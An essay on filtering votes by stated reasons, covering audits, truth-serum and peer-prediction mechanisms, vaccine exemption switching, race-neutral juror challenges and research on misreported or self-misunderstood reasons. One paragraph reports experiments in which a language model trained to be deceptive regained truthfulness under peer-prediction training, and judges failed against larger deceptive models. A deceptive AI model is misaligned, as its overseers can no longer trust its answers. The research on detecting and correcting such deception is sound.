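Ben-Porath and colleagues come close to describing evidence of a motive in their example of a city that may build a hospital. A resident can use medical records or proof of past emergency visits to show that a nearby hospital would be valuable to them. This evidence shows that the resident has a good reason to want the hospital, but not that this is why they want it. They might mainly hope that it will raise the price of their house.

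A document proves a motive only if nobody without that motive could present it. A payslip from a shop fails this test, since some shop assistants want the ban for religious reasons. A letter about tired shop workers that Ruth sent to a newspaper five years ago is better evidence, because Sam can't now write a letter from five years ago. But once people learn that such letters count, they can write them before the next vote. Ruth's letter also doesn't show that concern for the workers is still her reason.

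The difficulty also depends on what the filter requires. Ruth's letter may be enough if the filter only requires an acceptable reason, but if it excludes wants that come from contempt, people have to show that contempt plays no part, and it is hard to think of a document that could prove that. There may be good evidence of a bad motive, such as a message in which Sam tells a friend to talk about the workers and not mention the Sabbath, but Sam has no reason to show it to the officials, so they would have to look for it.

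### Checking some of the claims

Officials can't investigate everybody, but occasional checks can deter lies if the penalty is large enough. Suppose they check each claim with probability *p*, always discover the truth when they check, and fine liars an amount *F*. A lie that gains *g* then leaves the liar worse off on average when *pF* > *g*.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, use this calculation to design audits for benefits, loans and similar claims. Their examples of real penalties show how much the necessary rate of checking varies. China fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. If exporters would otherwise keep the whole turnover, checking just over 20% of them is enough at the lower rate and just over 10% at the higher one. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the unpaid amount plus a fee of up to $100.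 With a $5 toll and the full fee, the state would have to catch more than about 4.8% of evaders (5/105).

Sam's gain is harder to estimate because his lie may not affect the vote. Suppose the ban is worth $1,000 to him and his lie has a 10% chance of deciding the result. He gains $100 on average, so if the officials check 5% of claims, the fine must exceed $2,000 to deter him. If six believers agree to lie and know this will pass the ban, each gains the full $1,000, and the fine must exceed $20,000. If all 25 believers share the six liars' fines, each fine must exceed about $83,000.

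Checks can also work without fines if officials make them before the decision. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) derive the best rule for choosing between a new policy and the status quo when checking a claim costs money but reveals the truth. People can cast a plain vote, which has a fixed weight, or make a specific claim, which can carry more weight, minus a deduction for the cost of a check. Officials check a claim only if it is *decisive*, meaning that the result would be different if the same person had cast a plain vote. If a check shows that someone lied, officials choose the outcome that person opposes.

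Suppose a plain vote is worth 3 points, and officials deduct 2 points from each claim to account for checking it. Ruth makes a claim worth 10 points in favour of the ban, Omar makes one worth 12 against it, and Sam casts a plain vote in favour. The total is 8 + 3 − 10 = 1, so the ban passes. If Ruth had cast a plain vote, the total would have been −4 and the ban would have failed, so the officials check her claim. They don't check Omar's, because the ban would still have passed if he had cast a plain vote.

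People whose plain votes count least have the most to gain from a false claim. Erlanson and Kleiner's best rule therefore raises the lowest weights, so fewer claims need checking. For the town, this suggests giving Sam's vote some weight even if the officials think his reason deserves none.

Under this rule, a lie that changes the result always leads to a check, so nobody gains by lying alone, but a group can still defeat the rule. In the town's filtered vote, six lying believers would produce a count of 41 to 40. Every supporter's claim would then be decisive, and the checks would expose the liars. With a seventh liar, the count would be 42 to 40, no single claim would be decisive, and the ban would pass without any checks. Officials could add random checks, but the penalties would have to be large enough to deter the whole group.

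All these rules depend on checks that reveal the truth. Erlanson and Kleiner have in mind private information based on hard facts, but an investigation of Sam's motives would sometimes reach the wrong conclusion. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) points out that with unreliable checks, penalties also fall on people who told the truth. Suppose investigators catch 70% of the liars they check but wrongly accuse 20% of the honest people they check. With checks on 5% of claims, the fine must now exceed about $2,860 to deter Sam. Ruth would then lose about $29 on average for giving her real reason. If investigators accused honest people as often as liars, and Ruth had as much to gain as Sam from having her vote counted, any fine large enough to deter him would also deter her.

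One of the paper's alternatives needs no checks in a large population, but its designer must know the true distribution of types. For the town, this means knowing how many residents have each motive.

### Prelec's truth serum

When nobody can check an answer, officials can still pay people according to how their answers compare with everyone else's. In 2004, the economist Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which asks people to choose an answer and to predict what share of the others will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer *k* receives the score

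log(*x̄<sub>k</sub>* / *ȳ<sub>k</sub>*) + α Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x̄<sub>j</sub>* log(*y<sub>j</sub>* / *x̄<sub>j</sub>*).

Here *x̄<sub>j</sub>* is the share of people who choose answer *j*, *y<sub>j</sub>* is this person's prediction of that share, *ȳ<sub>j</sub>* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and α is a positive number. The term before the plus sign is the *information score*, which is high for answers that are more common than people predicted. The rest is the *prediction score*, which is highest when a prediction matches the actual shares.

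Honesty is rewarded because people's own motives are evidence about other people's. Suppose the supporters of the ban know that their town is equally likely to be devout or secular, and that 60% of supporters in a devout town want the ban for doctrinal reasons, compared with 20% in a secular one. The others want it for the sake of the workers. Given his own motive, Sam thinks there is a 75% chance that the town is devout, while Ruth, given hers, puts the chance at a third. He therefore predicts that 50% of supporters will answer "doctrine", and she predicts 33%. If there are many supporters and they all answer honestly, the information scores are as follows, using natural logarithms.

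| | Devout town | Secular town |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "doctrine" | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Answering "workers" | −0.34 | 0.24 |

Sam expects 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11 points, if he truthfully answers "doctrine", and −0.19 if he answers "workers". Ruth expects 0.05 points for telling the truth and −0.28 for lying. Sam's answer has almost no effect on his prediction score, so both do best by being honest if they care only about their scores.

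This is consistent with the earlier proof that officials can't treat Ruth and Sam differently when they want the same thing. When people are uncertain about each other, that proof requires Ruth and Sam to have the same expectations about everyone else. The truth serum works because their expectations differ. If Sam could infer nothing about his neighbours from his own motive, his expected score for each answer would be the same as Ruth's.

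Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly by asking people whether they recognised various items. Researchers can catch false claims of recognition by including invented items, but they have no similar way to catch a misreported motive.

### Peer prediction and written answers

The economists Nolan Miller and Richard Zeckhauser and the computer scientist Paul Resnick proposed a related method, *peer prediction*, in 2005. The designer uses each person's answer to predict the answer of a randomly chosen peer, and pays the person according to how good the prediction was. People don't have to predict anything themselves. The score is log Pr(peer's answer | own answer). Unlike the truth serum, this method requires the designer to know how people's answers are related.

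With the numbers above, the designer predicts a 50% chance that the peer answers "doctrine" if Sam answers "doctrine", and a 33% chance if Sam answers "workers". Sam thinks the chance is 50%, so he expects a score of −0.69 if he is honest and −0.75 if he lies, because the lie leads to a worse prediction.

Written reasons are harder to score, since nobody can list every possible text and its probability. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to estimate how likely one person's text is, given another's. A second version also gives the model a synopsis, such as the abstract of a paper under review, so reviewers earn nothing extra for repeating it. Before scoring, a language model rewrites each text in a standard style so that people aren't rewarded merely for writing alike.

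Lu and colleagues tested the methods on reviews of machine-learning papers and of businesses on Yelp. Removing information from reviews lowered their scores. On the papers, human reviews scored higher on average than reviews by GPT-4, which scored higher than reviews by the weaker GPT-3.5. The methods can therefore recognise effort, at least relative to those models. But reviewers of the same paper describe the same object, whereas Ruth's reasons may give little information about Sam's.

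Another approach scores a text against a known correct answer. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) contrasts *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024), which takes this approach, with Lu and colleagues' peer comparisons. It can work for a grader whose marks an instructor later checks. The town is asking Sam about his motives because it has no correct account of them, so it can't score his text this way.

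### Outbidding a stake in the result

Lu and colleagues' model assumes that reviewers care about their payment and the effort of writing, but not about what happens to the paper they review. Sam, however, cares about the ban. If lying gains him $100 on average, the truth serum's 0.30-point advantage for honesty will keep him honest only if each point is worth more than about $330. Under peer prediction, the advantage is only about 0.06 points, so each point must be worth more than about $1,700.

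Large payments don't have to cost the town much overall. If α is 1, the truth serum's scores add up to zero, so some residents pay others. But that makes honesty risky, because at $330 a point, Sam would lose about $195 on his information score if he answered "doctrine" and the town turned out to be secular. The officials would have to make people take part or pay them a fee.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, gives a general condition for paying advisers whose reports also influence a decision. Honest advice survives if

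γ > *D* + 2*L*ε.

Here γ is how much more an honest report earns than the best false one, and *D* is the most the adviser could gain from influencing the decision. The last term covers a different kind of cheating, in which a report influences the standard used to score it. This could happen if one language model reads Sam's essay, decides on the ban and then grades the essay. The size of that influence is ε, and *L* measures how strongly the payment depends on the standard.

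Raising all the payments increases γ and *L* together but doesn't change *D*. Suppose honesty earns 0.30 points more than lying (γ), *L* is 1 point and *D* is $100. If ε is 0.05, each point must be worth more than $100 / (0.30 − 0.10) = $500. If ε is 0.15 or more, the condition fails however much each point is worth. Della Penna therefore recommends letting the decision use everyone's reports but basing each person's payment on evidence that their own report can't influence.

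### When a whole group gives the same reason

In the truth serum and peer prediction, honesty is the best choice if other people are honest. Suppose instead that all the ban's supporters agree to answer "workers". Under the original peer prediction method, each would score log 0.67, or −0.41, compared with an average of −0.66 if they were all honest. A believer who broke the agreement would score −0.69. Lying together therefore earns them more money than honesty and also gets them the ban.

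Later designs remove the extra reward for conformity. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses the score log Pr(peer's answer | own answer) − log Pr(peer's answer), which measures how much an answer improves the prediction of the peer's answer. If everyone is sure to say "workers", the peer's answer is already fully predictable, so each answer scores zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that when everyone starts with the same beliefs, no equilibrium gives a higher average score than honesty.

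This removes the financial reason to collude, but not the political one. In the example, honest supporters average only about 0.014 points per comparison. If being honest would lose them a ban that each values at $1,000, a point would have to be worth more than $72,000 to make up for it. Della Penna says that separating decisions from scoring does not solve collusion.

Lu and colleagues discuss earlier work on peer grading in which everyone's best joint strategy was to use the same shortcut instead of doing the work. Their synopsis method addresses this problem. If the believers all copy a campaign leaflet about tired shop workers, the officials can show the leaflet to the model, and the copied passages will earn nothing extra. To earn more, the believers would have to add other details that help predict each other's texts, which takes more coordination.

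Qiu and colleagues also prove that when group members start with different beliefs, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the pool of participants and predictors is large and diverse enough, because a lie aimed at particular people then gains little. The proof assumes that the starting beliefs are independent draws from one population. Members of a congregation who have discussed the vote together are unlikely to fit that assumption.

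Qiu and colleagues' experiments with language models are encouraging for a different use of peer prediction. Earlier training had made a model with 8 billion parameters deceptive. When they trained it to give answers with high peer-prediction scores, it regained most of its lost truthfulness, even when a model with 0.135 billion parameters calculated the scores. Models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. But the experiments measured truthfulness by whether answers were correct, and the models had no stake in a decision like the ban.

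### Informative but insincere answers

Even a perfect measure of how much two texts have in common would not measure sincerity. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) bases its scores on *mutual information*, which measures how much a reader can learn about one text from another. Rewriting a text without learning anything new can't increase its mutual information with a reference text, and a reversible rewriting doesn't reduce it either. Suppose every believer writes about "exhausted staff" and every other supporter writes about "tired workers". Anyone who knows the code can recover all the real motives, so the texts are as informative as honest ones, but a filter based on their literal meaning will accept everybody.

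Xu and colleagues reply to such concerns with tests on reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They make a text's opinions more favourable or less so, or exaggerate every claim, and check whether the score goes up. They also reverse a text's verdict and check whether the score falls. Grades from a language model agreed best with human ratings, but people could raise them by manipulating the text. Scores based on mutual information were much harder to inflate. Officials who just ask a language model how convincing a reason is would therefore be using the method that is easier to game. These tests can show that exaggeration doesn't raise the score, but none of them compares a writer's stated reason with the real one.

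The officials could instead ask two of Sam's neighbours what motivates him, and pay them according to how well one answer predicts the other. The neighbours would at least be describing the same thing, as two reviewers of a paper do. Both would find it easiest to repeat what Sam says in public, so the officials could use his public statement as the synopsis and pay only for what the neighbours add to it. Neighbours who want the ban would still have a reason to add nothing.

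## What people do when their reasons decide the outcome

American states have long required vaccinations for school entry but excuse some children depending on the reasons their parents give, so these rules are justification filters in everyday use. All states accept medical reasons, most accept religious ones, and some accept philosophical or personal beliefs. Several states have stopped accepting certain reasons but still count how many parents give the remaining ones, so their records show how often people in Sam's position find another reason.

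### Vermont's religious exemption

Vermont abolished its philosophical vaccine exemption in 2016 and kept its religious one. According to Valley News (2025), parents who want a religious exemption only have to fill out a form, while a medical exemption needs a health practitioner's signature. On the religious form, parents attest to "holding religious beliefs opposed to immunization".

*Religious Vaccine Exemptions in Kindergartners* (Williams, Rice and colleagues, 2019) compared the five school years before the change in Vermont with the two years after it. The average share of kindergartners with a religious exemption rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. A religious revival is unlikely to explain the increase, since Vermont had ranked 48th of the 50 states in religiosity the year before.

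Over the same period, the share of children with any nonmedical exemption fell from 5.7% to 3.7%, so philosophical exemptions must have covered about 5.2% before the change. If all the new religious exemptions went to families who would otherwise have claimed a philosophical one, about 62% of those families switched reasons and 38% stopped claiming an exemption.

The figures can't show that any particular parent switched, because each year's kindergartners are different children. Some of the new claims may have been honest. A parent with both religious and philosophical objections could have ticked either box before 2016 but only one afterwards. National figures are ambiguous too. Religious exemptions averaged 1.63% in states that accepted only religious reasons and 0.41% in states that also accepted personal beliefs. Secular parents in the first group of states may have claimed religious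 reasons, or religious parents in the second group may have chosen the broader category. Williams and colleagues suspect that parents replaced one reason with another, and they cite two small studies of individual parents that also suggest this, but they say more research on individuals is needed to confirm it.

The closest evidence about individuals comes from Michigan, which requires parents to attend a session with a health educator before they can get a nonmedical exemption. After legal challenges, the state told educators to stop discussing religious objections, which made a religious exemption easier to get than a philosophical one. In 2018, Mashinini, Lagerwey and colleagues interviewed seven of these educators (*Methods of Current Practice*, 2022). One said that parents who used to write "philosophical" on the form now knew to write "religious", because that would stop the questions.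 Another said that some parents wrote "religious" even after a conversation had shown that their objection was not religious.

Seven educators' impressions are weak evidence of how common this was, and none of the parents gave their own account. But the educators described a change in what parents wrote when the accepted reasons had stayed the same and only the amount of questioning had changed. A change in belief does not easily explain that.

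Vermont's filter did have a lasting effect on total exemptions. Valley News reports that 3% of children had religious exemptions in the 2023–24 school year. USAFacts found that the state's nonmedical exemption rate was 2.2 percentage points lower in 2024–25 than ten years earlier, although the rate rose in all but three states. Some parents may have been unwilling to claim a religious belief they didn't hold. Others may have used the old exemption only because it was convenient, and vaccinated their children once it was gone.

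### California's medical exemptions

California went further with Senate Bill 277, which ended exemptions for both religious and other personal beliefs starting in the 2016–17 school year. Parents who wanted an exemption now needed a doctor to state in writing why vaccination was unsafe for their child. UNC College of Arts & Sciences' *In California, medical exemptions from vaccinations go up after elimination of exemptions* describes a study of the law's first year by the geographer Paul Delamater and colleagues.

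| Share of kindergartners | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont, religious exemptions | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Vermont, all nonmedical exemptions | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| California, personal-belief exemptions | 2.37% | 0.56% |
| California, medical exemptions | 0.17% | 0.51% |
| California, all exemptions | 2.54% | 1.06% |

The remaining personal-belief exemptions in California belonged to children who had entered a two-year kindergarten programme before the law took effect. Medical exemptions tripled, but this increase was only about a fifth of the fall in personal-belief exemptions. The increase was largest in counties where personal-belief exemptions had been common, which is consistent with the same kinds of families now giving medical reasons.

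An innocent explanation is also possible. The law let doctors consider more than the standard medical reasons against vaccination, including family history. And some children with a real medical problem may previously have had personal-belief exemptions because those were easier to get.

Later evidence makes the innocent explanation less plausible as a full account. In 2017, Salini Mohanty and colleagues interviewed 40 health officers and immunisation staff. According to MDedge's *Medical exemptions spike after vaccine policy change*, the staff described doctors who advertised exemptions online for a fee and websites that taught parents how to get a doctor's approval. Some exemptions came from cardiologists, dermatologists and doctors at marijuana dispensaries. Axios' *California kindergarteners have low rate of vaccine-exemptions* (2023) reports that one doctor wrote almost a third of the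 medical exemptions in San Diego's school district.

Medical exemptions reached 0.9% in 2018–19, according to the California Department of Public Health. The state then passed laws to control them, and since 2021 doctors have had to issue new exemptions through a state database and follow national medical criteria. By 2024–25 the rate had fallen to 0.1%, lower than before Senate Bill 277. The rate would not have fallen so far if most of the earlier increase had come from children who met the standard criteria, though strict criteria may exclude some children whose doctors sincerely think they need an exemption.

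Like the medical records in the hospital example, the database doesn't show a person's motives. A child with a severe allergy to a vaccine qualifies even if the parents' real objection is philosophical.

Some parents may have avoided the vaccination requirement without stating a reason. California does not require vaccinations for children in home-based private schools or in independent study without classroom teaching, and children with special education plans keep their services regardless of vaccination. The California Department of Public Health's *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2024-2025* shows that unvaccinated or partly vaccinated children in these groups rose from 0.5% of kindergartners in 2016–17 to 3.1% in 2024–25. In El Dorado County, 95.6% of kindergartners in classroom-based schools had all their required vaccinations, compared with 39.6% in virtual schools. The law is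 probably not the only cause, since independent study expanded during the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* found no link between the law and homeschooling rates up to 2020.

### How much the paperwork matters

Other states saw less switching than California. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* found that medical exemptions in New York did not rise after the state repealed nonmedical ones in 2019. *State Repeal of Nonmedical Vaccine Exemptions and Kindergarten Vaccination Rates* (Bald, Gold and Yang, 2025) compared four states that had ended all nonmedical exemptions with states that had kept them. Within three years, total exemptions fell by 3.2 percentage points relative to the other states, while medical exemptions rose by 0.4. If all the new medical exemptions came from families who had lost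 another kind, roughly one in nine of those families switched to a medical reason. Vermont and Washington, which had ended only some nonmedical exemptions, had smaller and less lasting gains in vaccination.

Estimates for California alone depend on the method. Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues (2019), in *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions*, compared California with a weighted mix of other states that had matched it before the law. They estimated that nonmedical exemptions fell by 2.4 percentage points and medical exemptions rose by 0.4. When they compared counties instead, they estimated that nonmedical exemptions fell by 3.9 points and medical exemptions rose by 2.4, which implies much more switching from one to the other. Both comparisons showed a clear increase in vaccination.

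The contrast with Vermont suggests that people switch reasons more often when the new reason needs only their own signature. Vermont's families may differ from New York's in other ways, but the Michigan interviews also suggest that parents respond to small differences in the effort required.

### Race-neutral reasons for removing jurors

Most parents complete an exemption form only a few times, but trial lawyers have to justify themselves much more often, and their employers can train them to do it. American lawyers may remove a limited number of prospective jurors by *peremptory challenge*, normally without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not use these challenges to remove jurors because of their race, and it later extended the rule to other lawyers.

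A *Batson* objection has three steps. The objecting side points to circumstances that suggest discrimination, the other lawyer gives a race-neutral reason, and the judge decides whether removing the juror was purposeful discrimination. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the decision in *Batson* but wanted to abolish peremptory challenges, warning that any prosecutor could easily come up with a neutral reason and that judges would struggle to second-guess it. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Court held that the reason given at the second step doesn't have to be persuasive or even plausible. The prosecutor had cited a juror's long, unkempt hair and his beard. A judge can still disbelieve such a reason at the third step, but to do so must conclude that a lawyer, often one the judge sees every week, has lied to the court.

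In *A Stubborn Legacy* (2012), Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien studied more than 7,000 prospective jurors whom prosecutors could have removed in 173 North Carolina capital trials. Prosecutors removed 52.6% of the Black jurors and 25.7% of the others. For a random sample, Grosso and O'Brien also recorded facts that might justify a removal, such as reservations about the death penalty or a family member's criminal record. After they accounted for these facts, a Black juror's odds of removal were still about 2.5 times another juror's.

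A study like this can't prove why a prosecutor removed a particular juror, because the reason may have been something in the juror's manner that the transcript doesn't show. But race-neutral explanations would have to account for a large gap across many trials and prosecutors, and the obvious ones did not.

Direct evidence shows that prosecutors learned which reasons to give. In a training video from about a year after *Batson*, the Philadelphia prosecutor Jack McMahon advised colleagues to question Black jurors at length and write down something they could cite later. In the 1990s, a training course for North Carolina prosecutors included a handout called "Batson Justifications: Articulating Juror Negatives", which listed acceptable reasons such as a juror's age, attitude, appearance and body language. In 2012, a state judge found that one prosecutor had used the handout to answer objections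 in court.

A handout like this could help an honest lawyer put a vague but legitimate worry into words. It also helps a dishonest lawyer in the way the hostess in Tel Aviv helped her visitor, and both lawyers give the judge the same explanation.

Higher courts rarely catch prosecutors who give dishonest reasons for removing jurors. *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (2020), by Elisabeth Semel and colleagues at Berkeley, reviewed 683 decisions of California's intermediate appeal courts. Prosecutors had removed Black jurors in about 72% of the cases, and the courts found a *Batson* violation in 18 of the 683 (2.6%). In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the Supreme Court did find discrimination in a 1987 trial, but only because the defence had obtained the prosecutors' notes. The prosecutors had highlighted the names of Black prospective jurors and marked them with a "B", and then gave the trial judge a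 list of neutral reasons.

### Rules that don't depend on intent

Washington's Supreme Court changed the test in 2018 with General Rule 37. A judge must now refuse a peremptory challenge if an objective observer *could* view race or ethnicity as a factor in it, so the judge no longer has to decide whether the lawyer is lying. The rule defines this observer as someone who knows that unconscious bias, as well as deliberate discrimination, has unfairly kept people off juries.

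The rule also treats certain reasons as presumptively invalid because lawyers have often used them against minority jurors. They include distrusting the police, having a close relationship with someone who has been arrested, and living in a high-crime neighbourhood. Lawyers who want to cite a juror's demeanour must raise it in time for the judge or the other side to confirm it.

California adopted a similar law, *AB 3070*, in 2020 and has applied it to criminal trials since 2022. Its test is whether there is a substantial likelihood that an objectively reasonable person would view race or another protected characteristic as a factor. A lawyer who gives a presumptively invalid reason must show by clear and convincing evidence that it is unrelated to bias.

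These reforms still depend partly on what lawyers say, and lawyers can respond to a published list of bad reasons by looking for others. But a lawyer who finds a better reason may still lose if the removal looks suspicious in context, for instance because the lawyer kept a white juror who gave the same answers. The reforms also hurt lawyers with honest reasons, just as the town investigators' mistakes hurt Ruth. A prosecutor may sincerely worry that a juror who distrusts the police will reject an officer's testimony, and the new rules make it much harder to act on that worry. Arizona chose Marshall's solution and abolished peremptory challenges in 2022, so lawyers there can no longer misreport their reasons for using them.

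### Criteria that follow the favoured candidate

Court records show only the choices that lawyers made, but experimenters can change a candidate's sex or race and keep everything else the same. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004), the psychologists Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley asked male students to choose between a man and a woman for a job at a construction company. One applicant had more education and the other had more experience. About three quarters of the students chose the man when he had more education, but fewer than half chose the woman when she did. The students were also more likely to call education the most important qualification when the man had more of it.

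Nobody in this experiment had to say anything false about the applicants, because the man had either more education or more experience, and either could be a good reason to hire him. The bias shows only in a comparison of the groups, so an official who interviewed one student would have found nothing wrong. In other studies in the series, participants made college admissions decisions and favoured Black applicants, again by emphasising whichever qualifications those applicants had.

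Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found a similar pattern in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). Participants assessed a man or a woman, either streetwise or well educated, for the job of police chief. They rated whichever strengths the man had as more important to the job, but did not do the same for the woman. For a job as a professor of women's studies, the bias favoured women. The bias disappeared when participants had to commit to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex.

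The original preference for men may not be stable, since Warren Tierney and colleagues did not find it when they repeated the police chief study on a larger scale in *Creative Destruction in Science* (2020). This gives reason to doubt the size and direction of the bias in any one experiment. It is weaker evidence on whether people shift their criteria when they have a favourite, because participants who prefer neither applicant have no preference to justify.

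*Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications* (Sommers and Norton, 2007) connects this work to *Batson* through an experiment on jury selection. Students, law students and practising lawyers acted as a prosecutor and removed one of two men from a jury. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was sceptical of statistics. The defendant was Black, and Sommers and Norton varied which man was Black. Participants removed the Black man about 63% of the time, but very few mentioned race. Most cited the misconduct articles or the scepticism, depending on whom they had removed.

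Uhlmann and Cohen's remedy would only partly help the town. If the officials had to decide how much each reason counts before they knew who would give it, they could not adjust the weights to favor their friends. But Sam would still see the weights before he filled in his form.

### People who give up money to be honest

All this evidence comes from settings where a false or selective reason was useful. Experiments on lying show that people don't simply say whatever works. In a common design, participants roll a die in private, report the number and receive more money for higher numbers. The experimenter can't see individual rolls but knows what the average should be.

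Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 such studies in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, covering more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die pays a dollar per dot, people who report honestly would earn $3.50 on average, and people who always report a six would earn $6. The average in the combined data corresponds to about $4.10. Larger prizes made little difference, even when the maximum payment rose from a few cents to about $50.

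Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments to find out why people hold back from lying. Their results fit best with people having both a dislike of lying and a wish to look honest to others. The dislike of lying is the preference for honesty that Kartik and colleagues' mechanisms require, so that assumption is realistic for many people, though not everyone.

People can be honest in group decisions too. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) had groups of students guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student privately saw a ball drawn from the jar, and the group then voted. Some groups could discuss the question in typed messages before voting. The experimenters varied the voting rule and each student's possible earnings. In some groups everyone wanted the correct answer, while in others some students earned more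 from one jar than from the other.

Most students with conflicting interests truthfully revealed their ball, although theory predicts that they will often lie or say nothing useful. Other students took the information into account. Without discussion, different voting rules led to clearly different decisions. Discussion improved the decisions and reduced these differences. The results are encouraging for deliberative democrats and show that models such as Austen-Smith and Feddersen's can overstate how much people will lie.

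### Why the two bodies of evidence differ

Higher stakes are one possible explanation. A parent who believes that a vaccine will injure a child has much more to gain from a false answer than a student reporting a die roll. The meta-study found little effect of stakes, but it covers only prizes up to about $50, so it doesn't show what people would do for something they care about deeply. Stakes are also a poor explanation for the hiring experiments, where participants shifted their criteria even though they gained nothing from the choice.

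The difficulty of proving a lie doesn't seem to be enough to explain why people misreport their reasons. Parents and lawyers can rarely be caught lying about their motives, but neither can people who roll a die in private, and most of them still hold back. Deniability may matter more because it lets people lie and still look honest. A student who reports a six knows that the experimenter may suspect a lie, whereas a lawyer who cites a juror's body language gives a reason that honest lawyers also give, and *Batson* makes judges reluctant to question it.

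The difference that fits the most evidence is whether the false reason feels like a lie. Someone who misreports the number on a die or the colour of a ball contradicts what they have just seen. Reasons are less definite. One of the Michigan educators said that some parents write that they don't believe in vaccines and see that as a religious reason. A prosecutor who removes a juror for avoiding eye contact may be describing something that really happened. The students who hired the better-educated man were right about his education, but how much importance they gave it depended on his sex. Some of these people may have believed their own explanations. If so, a dislike of lying would not have stopped them from giving those explanations.

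Nobody has tested the three explanations against each other in a single experiment. A researcher could assign participants an option to favour in a group decision and let them defend it with either a false claim or a true but irrelevant consideration. If the stakes and the risk of exposure were the same for both, a preference for the irrelevant consideration would show how much the feeling of lying matters.

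This distinction suggests that a filter should ask for facts where possible. Residents may be fairly honest if officials ask how many hours they work on Sundays, but much less honest if officials ask why they want the ban. The filter can also fail even if most people tell the truth. In an experiment with only two possible reports, if people as a group forgo three quarters of the gains from lying, a quarter of those who could gain by lying do so. If a quarter of the town's 25 believers lied, that would be about six people, enough to pass the ban.

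## People who are wrong about their own reasons

A filter on stated reasons can fail even if nobody lies. Vera, another supporter of the Sunday ban, learned as a child that Sunday trading is a sin. She stopped going to services years ago and now believes she wants the ban for the sake of shop workers. But if the town guaranteed every shop worker a weekday off, she would want the ban just as much. If all 25 believers were like Vera, the officials would count 60 residents in favour and 40 against, as if all 25 had lied. How many people are like her depends on how well people know their own reasons, which psychologists have disputed since the 1970s.

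### Explanations that sound plausible

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

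People also cited influences that had made no difference. Students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, and some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions with widely shared ideas about what causes what. On this account, whether people are right about their reasons depends on whether the real influence is noticeable and plausible.

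Nisbett and Wilson admitted they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong. The stockings study also can't show which people were mistaken, since someone who took the pair on the right might have chosen that same pair in any position.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to identify individuals who give wrong reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of every 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen. Participants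 noticed immediately in 46 of 354 switched trials (13%). Including those who said later that they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%.

Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the wrong face had, which could not have been their real reason. Others mentioned something that only the original face had, such as a smile, which suggests that they still remembered part of their real reason. Three raters compared explanations given after a switch with explanations of real choices, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty.

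Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement, from 1 to 9, with 12 statements, including one about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged, and participants read their answers aloud and explained them. Participants noticed about 41% of the reversals at once, and more than half went undetected even after the debriefing. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

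People were more likely to notice that an answer had been reversed when their rating was more extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals when the rating was at either end of the scale.

These experiments show that people can sincerely and fluently invent reasons, but not how often they do so when nobody has tampered with their answers. Someone who forgets which end of a scale they marked may also find good arguments on both sides, so their defence of the reversed answer need not be empty.

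### People who say they have no reason

Some people can't give the officials any reason at all. In 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues interviewed people about a story in which a brother and sister have sex once. The siblings use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said this was wrong. When they mentioned harms such as birth defects, the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded them. By the end, 68% still disapproved, and many said they just knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and thought it showed that people base moral judgments on quick feelings and look for reasons afterwards.

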